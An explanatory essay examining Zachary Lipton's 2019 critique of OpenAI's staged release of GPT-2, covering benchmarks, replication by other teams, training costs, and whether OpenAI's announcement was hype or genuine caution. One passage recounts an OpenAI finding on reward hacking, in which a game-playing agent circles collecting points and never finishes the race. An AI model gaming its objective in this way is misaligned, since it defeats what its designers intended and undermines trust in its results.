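# Zachary Lipton's 2019 critique of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2

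## What OpenAI announced and what Lipton wrote

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and can generate text by choosing likely next words. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 and held back the larger versions because it feared misuse. The decision got wide press coverage, and many machine learning researchers objected to it. Three days later Zachary Lipton, then an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, published *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* on his blog, Approximately Correct. He argued that GPT-2 was a normal step in research many laboratories were pursuing, that OpenAI achieved nothing by withholding it, and that the press had no good reason to treat it as major news.

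### How a language model works

Most sentences that people write have never appeared before, so nobody can find the probability of a whole sentence by counting how often it occurs. Language models use the chain rule of probability instead, which splits the probability of a sequence into one factor per word:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. Suppose a model gives the first word of a three-word sentence a probability of 0.2, the second word 0.5 given the first, and the third word 0.1 given the first two. The sentence then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01.

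Any model gives long texts lower probabilities than short ones, so researchers compare models by perplexity, which corrects for length. Perplexity is the nth root of the inverse of the text's probability, where n is the number of words. In the three-word example, the inverse of 0.01 is 100, and its cube root is about 4.6. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 4.6 equally likely words at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

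The simplest way to estimate the factors is to count. Dive into Deep Learning's *Language Models*, a chapter of a textbook that Lipton co-wrote, does this with H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine*. In the part of the novel used for training, "the time" occurs 87 times and "traveller" follows it 47 times, so the estimated probability of "traveller" after "the time" is 0.54. But 87% of the three-word sequences in the last tenth of the novel do not appear in the earlier part, and counting alone gives them a probability of zero. GPT-2 and its immediate predecessors use a neural network, which computes the probabilities from its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and so can give a sensible probability to a sequence that was not in the training text.

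Lipton's post describes the two main uses of a trained model. The first is generating text. A program draws a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this with the longer sequence. The second is fine-tuning, in which researchers train the model further on examples of a particular task, such as answering questions. OpenAI was mostly worried about people using GPT-2 to generate text.

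### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI called it a direct scale-up of its earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper, describes how the team collected the pages. They gathered pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three "karma", a score that reflects other users' approval. They treated the score as a readily available sign that someone had found the page worth reading. This gave 45 million links. After the team removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles and cleaned up the rest, slightly over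 8 million documents remained. Lipton's post gives the number of links and OpenAI's announcement gives the number of remaining documents, which is why their figures differ.

The team trained four versions of different sizes and tested each on standard collections of text without further training. The results on two of these tests show how much size mattered. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which a person could do only with at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles.

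| Version (parameters) | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Status on 14 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 37.5 | published |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 26.4 | withheld |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 22.1 | withheld |
| 1,542 million | 8.6 | 17.5 | withheld |
| Best earlier result | 99.8 | 18.3 | |

The largest version set new records on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, the One Billion Word Benchmark, its perplexity was about 42, worse than the earlier best of 21.8. Radford and colleagues thought this was partly because the sentences in that dataset are shuffled, which destroys any longer structure. They also had the model answer questions about a passage, and it matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the 127,000-plus training examples available for the task.

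OpenAI also published samples of the model's writing and acknowledged that it had picked them by hand. It said that about half of the attempts were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but that the model could do badly on technical subjects. It also acknowledged errors such as fires burning under water in some samples.

That day, OpenAI published the technical paper, the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the three larger versions. Outsiders could read how the researchers had built the large model but could not check its results. The version they could download had twice the previous best perplexity on WikiText-103, and only the largest version beat that record.

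Withholding the model broke with custom. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how the field shares its work, Shevlane explains that machine learning researchers expect one another to promptly release the software behind a published paper. That software includes the trained model, which other researchers need to verify what the paper reports. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

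OpenAI called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker before telling the public, so that the maker can repair it. The comparison is loose, because no single maker could repair the problems that worried OpenAI. The misuses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It argued more generally that such systems lower the cost of producing fake content, and that the public would have to become more sceptical of text it found online.

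The announcement was also more tentative than much of the coverage. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and that some other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the results. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss publication norms, the shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. According to Vincent's ethics case study, *Open Source AI*, OpenAI released larger versions during the year and the full model in November.

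### Lipton's earlier criticism

Lipton had been complaining about inflated claims for AI since before he arrived at Carnegie Mellon. In 2017, as a doctoral student, he argued in Approximately Correct's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* that the public's great interest in AI and little knowledge of it had created a market for bad stories, and that too few journalists had the technical background to write good ones. The following year he told a conference that policymakers do not read the scientific literature "but they do read the clickbait that goes around", according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018).

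Lipton also criticized his own profession. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) named four common faults in machine learning papers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what actually produced an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. They took some of their examples from their own papers, and they warned that flawed scholarship could mislead the public. As an example of misused language, they objected that "reading comprehension", once a grand challenge of AI, had come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. OpenAI's announcement credited GPT-2 with "rudimentary reading comprehension" in its opening sentence, but Lipton did not comment on the phrase in his post.

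### The post itself

The post opens with a mocking account of the announcement ("puffy press release", animated dancing text) and a short definition of a language model. Lipton then compares GPT-2 with three recent systems. The first is ELMo, which the research group AllenNLP presented in 2018. It used large language models, some processing text forwards and some backwards, and what they had learned improved results on a range of other tasks. Google's BERT followed. It used the Transformer, the same kind of neural network as GPT-2, but learned by filling in blanks in a text instead of predicting the next word. The third is Music Transformer, from Google's Magenta team, which applied Transformer language modelling to piano music in December 2018. Lipton, who has a background as a musician, wrote that the long-range coherence of the pieces surprised him.

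Against that background, he found OpenAI's results "interesting but not surprising", an advance in the direction the whole field was already taking. OpenAI's own description of GPT-2 as a scale-up of GPT supports him. His choice of precursors is a little odd, though. Researchers valued ELMo and BERT mainly for what they added to other tasks, and Music Transformer generated music, so none of the three was known for writing long passages of English, the ability that worried OpenAI. Lipton leaves out GPT itself, the closest precursor. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that urged the company to release GPT-2, includes GPT in the same line of work.

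Lipton then cites two headlines, the Guardian's "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse" and Wired's "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Other coverage was calmer but also stressed the risk, such as MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), published on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous". Lipton draws two questions from the headlines and organises the rest of the post around them: was OpenAI right to withhold its code and data, and why was this news?

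He begins his discussion of the first question with an existing dispute among researchers on Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, had accused OpenAI of using talk of danger as clickbait. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had answered that the company was concerned about impersonation and fake news. Many academics sided with Anandkumar. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summed up the largely negative reaction among academic language researchers as the claims that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason to withhold it was to generate media hype.

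Lipton's position was more mixed than his post's title suggests. He accepted the first of Howard's two claims and only part of the second, and thought it possible that both sides had "an element of truth". OpenAI's staff often spoke about AI getting into the wrong hands, he wrote, and it was plausible that the fake articles had genuinely alarmed them. He also thought it likely that the company had orchestrated the media rollout. Later summaries tend to treat the critics as a group. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes many machine learning researchers as objecting to what they saw as a deliberate effort to create hype.

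Lipton agreed with OpenAI that technology for fabricating realistic text poses some risk to society. He said he had thought so since 2015, when he trained neural networks to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. OpenAI's announcement includes nearly the same example, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. But the decision to withhold the model puzzled him, because it made sense only if OpenAI had something that others lacked. He thought any of "tens of equally strong NLP labs" (NLP is natural language processing) could have produced the same advance within a month or two.

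Lipton writes that OpenAI was keeping the dataset, code and model weights private, but he never mentions that it had released the smallest version of the model along with the code for generating text. Someone who read only his account would think that OpenAI had released nothing but a paper. The omission makes the company look more secretive than it was, but it does little to weaken his argument, which is about the large model.

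His answer to the second question is about the economics of news. Lipton argues that AI, like Bitcoin or the Kardashians, has a built-in audience that looks for stories whatever has happened that day. Journalists are under pressure to produce more, he says, and the blogs of famous laboratories give them a steady supply of material that is just reliable enough to print, so the people who run those blogs can push almost any story they like. A communication researcher at Northwestern University objected in the comments that what was routine to Lipton was stunning to people with only a passing understanding of the field. Lipton agreed that the public ought to know the state of the art, but he thought a splashy press release mixed with a policy agenda was a poor way to tell them.

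Another commenter said that OpenAI had already addressed his main objection, since the announcement admitted that others could reproduce the model and said the aim was to gain time. Lipton replied that trying to address a problem is not the same as addressing it convincingly. He then restated his case, saying that the media blitz was unwarranted, that withholding "this particular model" achieved nothing, and that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion of malicious uses.

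## Whether withholding a model that others could build achieves anything

Lipton had believed since 2015 that text generators pose some risk, so his case against withholding GPT-2 does not depend on the model being harmless. It depends on the model being easy to replace. The argument in Lipton's post runs as follows:

1. GPT-2 is mainstream research of the kind the whole field was doing.
2. Any of "tens of equally strong NLP labs" would produce something like it in "a month or two".
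3. Withholding a model helps only if the laboratory has something that others lack.
4. OpenAI therefore achieved nothing by withholding GPT-2.

The argument has two gaps. A lead of a month or two is something that others lack, so the conclusion follows only if such a short lead is worth nothing. The second premise is about what other laboratories could produce, but a spammer needs a model that somebody has released.

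### New methods and new abilities

The first premise is true of GPT-2's methods. Radford and colleagues wrote that its design largely follows the earlier GPT's. They doubled the amount of text the model could consider at once to 1,024 tokens, enlarged its vocabulary and rearranged some of its internal steps. Their smallest version was equivalent to the original GPT. The main differences were the amount of training text and the size of the network.

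Some critics thought the results were just as ordinary. One researcher, whom Shevlane quotes, joked on Twitter that GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "So it's dangerous now." The figure is correct, but the comparison understates GPT-2's achievement, because the previous record holder, Google's Transformer-XL, had trained on the dataset's own Wikipedia articles, while GPT-2's training text left out Wikipedia.

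GPT-2's record results on seven of eight datasets also need some discounting. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 18.3, against an earlier best of 39.1, but the earlier models had trained only on that dataset's roughly two million tokens. On LAMBADA, the large drop in perplexity was relative to a result published in 2016. GPT-2 guessed the last word correctly 63.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier system.

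None of these tests measures the ability that worried OpenAI, which was writing long, coherent passages. Shevlane concludes that the quality of the generated text was new even though the basic methods were not. A senior member of OpenAI told him that it had seemed "a very significant qualitative advance". Lipton partly agreed, noting that the samples stayed coherent over longer stretches than earlier ones. The academic complaint that GPT-2 was "nothing special", as Howard summarised it, doesn't distinguish new methods from new abilities. Lipton's argument requires only that the methods were familiar, because that is what lets other laboratories catch up. There would have been nothing to withhold only if the abilities had been familiar too.

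Shevlane also points out that researchers get credit for each paper, so they publish in small steps, and no single step looks like the place to stop. The objection that a model is only slightly better than the last would apply to every model in such a series, including a dangerous one.

Five years later, Clark recalled in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, that when OpenAI's staff looked at GPT-2, they also saw the successors they could build simply by scaling it up. He wrote this knowing how well scaling had worked, but the technical paper already contained the evidence. Results had improved steadily with size, and even the largest version was still improving with more training. The prospect of larger models explains why a modest gain on a benchmark did not reassure OpenAI, but it is a weak reason for withholding GPT-2 itself, because any laboratory could read the same paper and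 draw the same conclusion about scaling.

### What a delay is worth

A commenter called Kaj reminded Lipton under the post that OpenAI had already answered the charge of futility by saying that it hoped to gain time. Lipton's reply made three points, two of them about publicity. The other repeated his conclusion that OpenAI achieved nothing, without explaining why extra time would be worthless. He added that OpenAI's "shallow discussion of dangers" had done little for public debate. This comes closer to an explanation, because extra time for discussion is worth little if the discussion is poor, but it doesn't address the harm that a delay might prevent.

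A simple formula gives the marginal effect of withholding, meaning the harm prevented compared with what would have happened had OpenAI released the model:

marginal effect = harm per month × months of delay × share of misusers with no substitute

The first term is the harm that people misusing the released model would do each month. A substitute is anything that would serve them about as well, such as a model they train themselves or low-paid writers.

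Suppose, with invented numbers, that misusers would do 100 units of harm a month, that withholding the model delays them by six months, and that half of them have no substitute. Withholding then prevents 100 × 6 × 0.5 = 300 units of harm. On assumptions closer to Lipton's, with a delay of two months and only one misuser in ten lacking a substitute, it prevents 100 × 2 × 0.1 = 20 units. It prevents none only if the monthly harm, the delay, or the share of misusers without a substitute is zero.

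The share should also reflect how much harm each misuser does. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible misusers into unskilled people with few resources, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones, in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode. They expected a gradual release to affect mainly the first two groups, since a determined, well-funded group could train its own model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that well-funded groups would do 80 of the 100 monthly units of harm. The share that counts is then at most 0.2, however few these groups are, and a six-month delay prevents no more than 120 units.

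OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse in 2019, so the first term may have been small. The formula also leaves out the harm to researchers who could not study the model, and any good use people made of the time. OpenAI used some of it to share the larger versions with four research organisations studying misuse, detection and bias. But when it decided to withhold the model, it had little idea how long the delay would be. Solaiman and colleagues admit that before the announcement they were unsure whether, and how quickly, other laboratories would publish similar systems.

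### Three models of similar size

In May OpenAI called its approach "staged release", meaning it would publish larger versions one after another and look for misuse in between. Before it published the largest version, three outside teams had released models of about the same size.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a model that writes news articles to order. The team worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At Brown University, two master's students led an attempt to train a model roughly equal to the one OpenAI had withheld, and *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) announced the result. The software company Salesforce released the third model, presented in *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) and designed to give users more control over the text.

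| Date in 2019 | Released by | Model and size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2, 117 million |
| May | OpenAI | GPT-2, 345 million |
| Late May | Grover team | Smaller versions for anyone; 1.5 billion for researchers who asked |
| August | OpenAI | GPT-2, 762 million |
| 22 August | Brown students | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, 1.63 billion |
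| September | Grover team | Grover, 1.5 billion, for anyone |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |

(OpenAI's later documents give slightly higher counts for the three smaller versions of GPT-2: 124, 355 and 774 million.)

Grover uses the same design as GPT-2 but was trained on news. Given a headline, a website's address and a date, it writes a matching article. In one test, paid raters scored articles from propaganda sites for trustworthiness on a three-point scale. The human-written articles averaged 2.19, and Grover's versions of them averaged 2.42. Some researchers had thought GPT-2 too hard to steer to be of much use for deception. Grover and CTRL were both easier to steer, and in this respect they suited a propagandist better than the model OpenAI was withholding. With CTRL, for example, a user could ask for text in the style of a particular Reddit forum, including one for conspiracy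 theories.

Zellers and colleagues built Grover to make a case for releasing such models. They trained several programs to tell its articles from human ones, where guessing would be right half the time. The best of the other programs reached 73% accuracy, and a version of Grover reached 92%. They concluded that defenders need access to strong generators, and Zellers told Shevlane that withholding them was the biggest danger. If that is right, withholding a model could do more harm than it prevents. But the team's own first release weakens the argument. In May they published detectors of every size but shared the largest generator only with researchers who emailed them, so defenders could use the detectors without everyone getting that generator. This separation was not very secure, however. Zellers checked applicants mainly by searching for their names online, and Shevlane raises the possibility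 that an attacker could recover a generator from the published detector.

The Brown students challenged OpenAI's decision more directly. They wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate and requiring specialist knowledge, but the two of them had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's published code and used links on Reddit to rebuild the training data, which OpenAI had withheld. They emailed the GPT-2 team several times with technical questions and got no answer. By Shevlane's account, their model's perplexities were generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 and better than those of the next size down. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading their dataset, OpenWebText, nearly 500,000 times a month.

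### What replication cost

Zellers and colleagues put the cost of training the largest Grover at about $25,000. They used 256 processor cores for two weeks, at $0.30 per core per hour, and spent another $10,000 on collecting the data. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on the same number of cores for about two weeks, which would have cost roughly as much at that price. The Brown students estimated $50,000 for one training run. These are small sums for a company or a state, but not for most individuals.

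The students used about $500,000 worth of computing in total, because they trained ten versions before finding that the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of this was wasted, and that a patient person could train one model for under $10,000.

Google gave the students free computing, and it supplied or supported the computing for Grover and CTRL too. Gokaslan said that Google wanted research papers that showed off its own chips, and that the head of the Google programme asked the students to release their model quietly. This qualifies Lipton's picture of many laboratories that could all do the work, because the skills were common but some of the people who had them needed a sponsor.

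### Feasible, but not in a month or two

The record supports Lipton's view that others could build the model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. At least one large laboratory had also been working in the same direction before the announcement. In January 2019, Google researchers had named generating realistic, long articles as a possible use of Transformer-XL. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that reading this had influenced the decision, because OpenAI wanted to frame the issue before Google released something in the usual way.

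Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. The lower figure roughly matches Grover, whose largest version was easy to get by email, and the upper figure matches the releases in September. The Brown model appeared a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement. Even the low estimate is at least twice as long as "a month or two".

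Lipton's figure is better as an estimate of how long it takes to build such a model. The Grover team started in April and finished in late May, so a capable group needed about two months. But a group first had to decide to build one, and then decide to release it.

Several developers of similar models held them back. Hugging Face, a company known for sharing its software, trained a version of GPT-2 soon after the announcement and said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the worry about fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2, and published the code without the weights. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a model with 1.4 billion parameters,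 and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped a plan to publish his replication.

This restraint makes Lipton's prediction hard to test. The date of the first public release does not show when other laboratories could build the model, and Hugging Face's early work suggests that some could quite soon. The restraint also resulted partly from OpenAI's decision. If OpenAI had released the full model in February, Hugging Face and AI21 would have had no schedule to follow. Lipton treated the behaviour of other laboratories as fixed, although OpenAI could influence it.

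How far such influence would extend is uncertain. Few of these groups held back because they were convinced the model was dangerous. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed from, and that they expected OpenAI to release its own soon anyway. According to the OpenAI employee, NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. A single team could also end the delay by releasing its own model, and nearly 500 organisations had papers at one leading conference in the field in 2020.

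After 22 August, Lipton's argument applied almost in full, because anyone able to run the largest GPT-2 could download a close substitute. OpenAI still waited until November to release the model, and explained then that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. Unlike its earlier justification, this one did not assume that withholding the model kept it from anyone. The senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release.

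Clark came to suspect that OpenAI's decision had shortened the delay. In his 2024 essay he wrote that people saw the company break with a norm and wanted to correct for it, and that there would probably have been fewer replications if OpenAI had released the model. The Brown team's full title, which ends "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits this explanation well. It fits the other two cases less well, because the Grover team wanted to study fake news, although they credited OpenAI with drawing attention to the problem, and Salesforce wanted a model that users could control. Even if Clark is right, releasing GPT-2 would not necessarily have kept the technology from more people, since everyone would have had the model from February.

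Clark also doubted that anyone could have controlled the technology for long. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019, doubled it to be cautious, and compared it with a cost of $250 to $500 in 2024, a fall of at least 200 times in five years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whose figures Willison (2026) quotes, put the original cost at about $43,000 and reported training a model with a better overall score on 22 tests for about $73, roughly 600 times less. As training gets cheaper, more misusers can get a substitute, so a laboratory eventually gains nothing by withholding a model of a given ability. In 2019 training still cost tens of thousands of dollars, which a determined team with a sponsor could afford but most would-be spammers could not.

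## Whether the announcement was publicity or caution

Lipton also objected to how OpenAI announced GPT-2. He and other critics saw hype in the announcement, which could mean that OpenAI overstated what it had built or how dangerous it was, that it sought attention, or, most seriously, that it only pretended to fear misuse. Any of these accusations can be true without the others. For example, people who are frightened by their own model may call reporters to spread the warning, and may exaggerate the danger because they are frightened.

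Lipton was firmest in suggesting that OpenAI sought attention, and his post called an orchestrated rollout likely. He called GPT-2 an impressive model and the paper good work, but considered the media blitz unwarranted. He did not accuse OpenAI of insincerity, though his tone sometimes came close, as when he introduced Clark as a communications manager turned policy director who had "donned his communications cap" to defend the company. In the comments he called the episode a "PR stunt", but OpenAI could have sought publicity and still wanted a serious discussion.

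Others went further. Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter, as Vincent (2019) reported for The Verge. François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, called it a fear-mongering publicity tactic, according to VentureBeat. In an interview with Vincent, Anandkumar took a milder view, close to Lipton's. She expressed "deep admiration" for the people at OpenAI and called automated misinformation a real threat, but said the work did not warrant so much media attention.

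Clark's reply to her on Twitter could not settle the dispute about OpenAI's motives, because a company that only wanted publicity would also have said that it feared misuse.

### The embargo and the demonstrations

Lipton's main evidence was that the big stories appeared "in lock step" with OpenAI's blog post. He was right about the timing. The technology news site The Next Web explained that OpenAI had emailed information to selected journalists under an embargo, meaning they agreed not to publish before a set time. The site was scathing about the coverage but described the embargo as ordinary practice. The embargo shows that OpenAI wanted coverage and planned for it, but not that it was insincere, because a laboratory that honestly wanted to warn the public could have done the same.

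The order in which people saw the large model is more awkward for OpenAI. Axios reporters tried it before the announcement, and VentureBeat said in its headline that OpenAI had let VentureBeat staff generate text. Outside researchers could download only the smallest version. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had, and concluded, "Yes, they intentionally blew it up." Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, told Vincent that the company had consulted outside experts about the risks, so Gardner may not have had all the facts.

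The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised the launch without taking a position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. It objected that OpenAI had given journalists access instead of arranging for them to discuss the model with independent experts. A reporter who tries a demonstration can judge whether the writing is fluent, but needs a specialist to explain how new the model is or how much harm it could do. The EFF also complained that OpenAI had published a bulleted list of risks but no rigorous assessment. It thought "responsible disclosure" was the wrong name for the policy, because that practice always ends in publication and OpenAI had set no publication date.

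Delip Rao, a specialist in text generation, told Vincent that the embargo had added to the distortion and that the press had been "primed with the narrative OpenAI set them". Brundage replied that OpenAI had told journalists the model sometimes breaks, and had hoped they would notice this in their own tests. He said some did, but fewer than OpenAI had imagined.

Lipton also cited OpenAI's record as evidence, writing that the company had a history of using its blog to push immature work into public view, often by stressing its safety aspects. His example was New York Times coverage of a finding about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest score it can. OpenAI had found that with the wrong scoring rule, the program learns behaviour its designers don't want. In a racing game that rewards points, for instance, it may circle around collecting them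 and never finish the race.

Lipton thought this too unsurprising for a national newspaper. But he gives only one example, and people who worry about safety have an honest reason to publicise safety findings. OpenAI's record supports the claim that it was good at getting attention, but that record is poor evidence about whether OpenAI's concerns were real.

### What OpenAI overstated

OpenAI was fairly open about what GPT-2 could and could not do. *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (Agarwal, 2019) noted that OpenAI published hundreds of unselected samples alongside its hand-picked ones. Sebastian Ruder, a language researcher who had just joined Google DeepMind, wrote in his newsletter issue *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* that the hand-picked samples were extremely coherent "if you're not concentrating", but he was still excited by them.

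The critics' doubts about the danger were better supported. In 2024, Clark wrote that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify its warning about each misuse it listed. For example, it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but had run no experiment to support its warning that people would use the model to impersonate others online.

OpenAI also mixed two messages. Soumith Chintala, the creator of the machine learning library PyTorch, praised Lipton's post on the day it appeared and described the problem more precisely than Lipton had. In a tweet that Agarwal reproduces, he wrote that the rollout had not properly separated a call for discussion about increasingly powerful language models from the unveiling of one "super-powerful" model. According to The Next Web, even the email to journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI systems in general.

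OpenAI later said it had meant that it was not completely sure the model was safe, not that it knew the model was dangerous. Headline writers can easily turn that into "too dangerous to release". Brundage conceded part of the point to Vincent within days, saying OpenAI "should have been more precise" in separating GPT-2's abilities from the risks of a broader class of systems. He also asked people to distinguish what OpenAI had said from what others had said about it.

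### What OpenAI's staff said about their motives

The best evidence that the concern was sincere is that OpenAI and its staff had raised it before the GPT-2 announcement. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by academics and OpenAI staff among others, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing findings for security reasons. In its charter, also from 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

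Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, drew attention to the 2018 report on 15 February 2019, two days before Lipton's post. Its lead author by then worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision. Replying to the general academic reaction, Howard wrote that a good-faith case against OpenAI would have to engage with what its researchers had said, and that he had not yet found one that did. He was undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model, but the following week he told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing, "even if they communicated it sub-optimally".

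Shevlane later interviewed members of OpenAI about the decision, giving them pseudonyms. The fullest account comes from "Cameron", the senior member who described GPT-2 as a qualitative advance. Cameron recalled colleagues saying that OpenAI should not release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around December or January, Cameron generated fake news in an airport, about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good the output had become. Colleagues grew more alarmed after Cameron sent them samples, along with the number of attempts each had taken so that nobody would think they were hand-picked.

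OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron said it also withheld the model as "a symbolic thing", and a colleague, "Robin", agreed that the decision was partly symbolic. Shevlane writes that GPT-2 presented a problem that needed a solution, but also that greater caution about publishing was an idea that needed a case to apply it to. OpenAI also wanted to frame the subject before Google did.

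Cameron also said that OpenAI had expected ridicule: "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out." If so, OpenAI was not simply trying to impress other researchers, but it could still have hoped to impress investors. As Shevlane notes, the company was moving away from being a nonprofit and raising capital in 2019, and some onlookers assumed this was the reason for the publicity.

Publicity and caution are compatible motives. A company that wants governments and the public to prepare for a risk has to get their attention, and one that wants to frame a debate has to be heard early. Lipton could therefore be right that OpenAI orchestrated the coverage, even if Clark is right that it feared misuse.

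The interviews have limits as evidence. Shevlane conducted them between 2019 and 2021, and at least some of Cameron's remarks date from 2020, a year or more after the events. By then OpenAI had publicly defended its decision, and its staff had an interest in remembering it as honest and farsighted. Because Cameron is a pseudonym, readers cannot check the recollections against the messages Cameron sent at the time. People working on policy also may not have known what part, if any, fundraising played.

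Shevlane was skeptical of some of what the interviewees said, but was not neutral, having argued for tighter control of AI research and joined DeepMind before making the final changes to the dissertation. Still, Cameron's account of hurrying to get ahead of Google is easier to believe because people who want to look purely cautious don't usually volunteer something so unflattering.

### Why a warning can look like a boast

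Shevlane argues that OpenAI would have attracted suspicion whatever its motives. To justify withholding a model, a laboratory has to say what the model can do that other available models cannot, and researchers make the same kind of statement to claim credit for an advance. Many university researchers already thought that company laboratories were better at marketing their papers and got more than their share of citations, so they took the warning about GPT-2 as another attempt to claim credit. Clark recalled that some people saw the whole thing as "weird marketing for a trinket".

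The critics had some reason to dislike a frightening story about their field even if it was true. Shevlane found that AI researchers usually try to play down the pace of progress in public. Many fear that inflated expectations will lead to disappointment and a collapse in funding, known as an "AI winter".

The wording of the announcement is weak evidence of insincerity, since a worried laboratory and a cynical one would both have to say that they had built something new and powerful. Their conduct could differ more. OpenAI could have let independent researchers test the large model before reporters did, and it would have given up little except some control over the story. Shevlane's argument does not explain why it didn't. That choice is stronger evidence against OpenAI than anything in the announcement, although inexperience with the press would explain it about as well as a desire for publicity.

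### Lipton's theory of AI news

Lipton blamed the press as well as OpenAI. He argued that the amount of news should depend on what has happened, but that publishers now produce AI stories to meet a constant demand. He said outlets fill the space by paraphrasing one another, and he named the blogs of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook as frequent sources.

A steady appetite for AI stories doesn't explain why GPT-2 got so much more attention than most of them. Lipton joked that among people who follow machine learning, it may briefly have overtaken Donald Trump's "fictitious state of emergency" as the biggest story in their feeds. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is a better explanation. The Next Web observed that the story immediately became about that decision, and that few outlets covered the research straightforwardly. One headline that Vincent quotes called the system "so powerful it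 must be kept locked up" and tied it to Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board the year before.

The first commenter under Lipton's post doubted that the demand existed before the coverage. The commenter wrote that most people who read about the Kardashians are not searching for them but click on a headline when they see it, and that much the same is true of AI and Bitcoin. If so, publishers partly create the demand that Lipton says they serve. This weakens his theory of news but strengthens his complaint about OpenAI, because a company that supplies an enticing headline is then more responsible for the attention it gets. Lipton did not reply to the comment.

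Lipton replied to a communication researcher from Northwestern, an example of an outsider astonished by routine progress. The researcher had followed machine learning since the 1980s and published a couple of papers in the area, yet did not know that programs could now write long, coherent passages. He admitted to having fallen for the hype "to a certain extent" and thanked Lipton for correcting him, but suggested that Lipton had lost sight of how remarkable such systems were compared with those of five years earlier.

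Howard had made a similar case two days before the post. He wrote that academics in the field look for technical innovations, while the public cares about surprise and social impact. Every layperson he had spoken to, he said, was stunned. He added that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that something can be done at all, and that OpenAI had done this.

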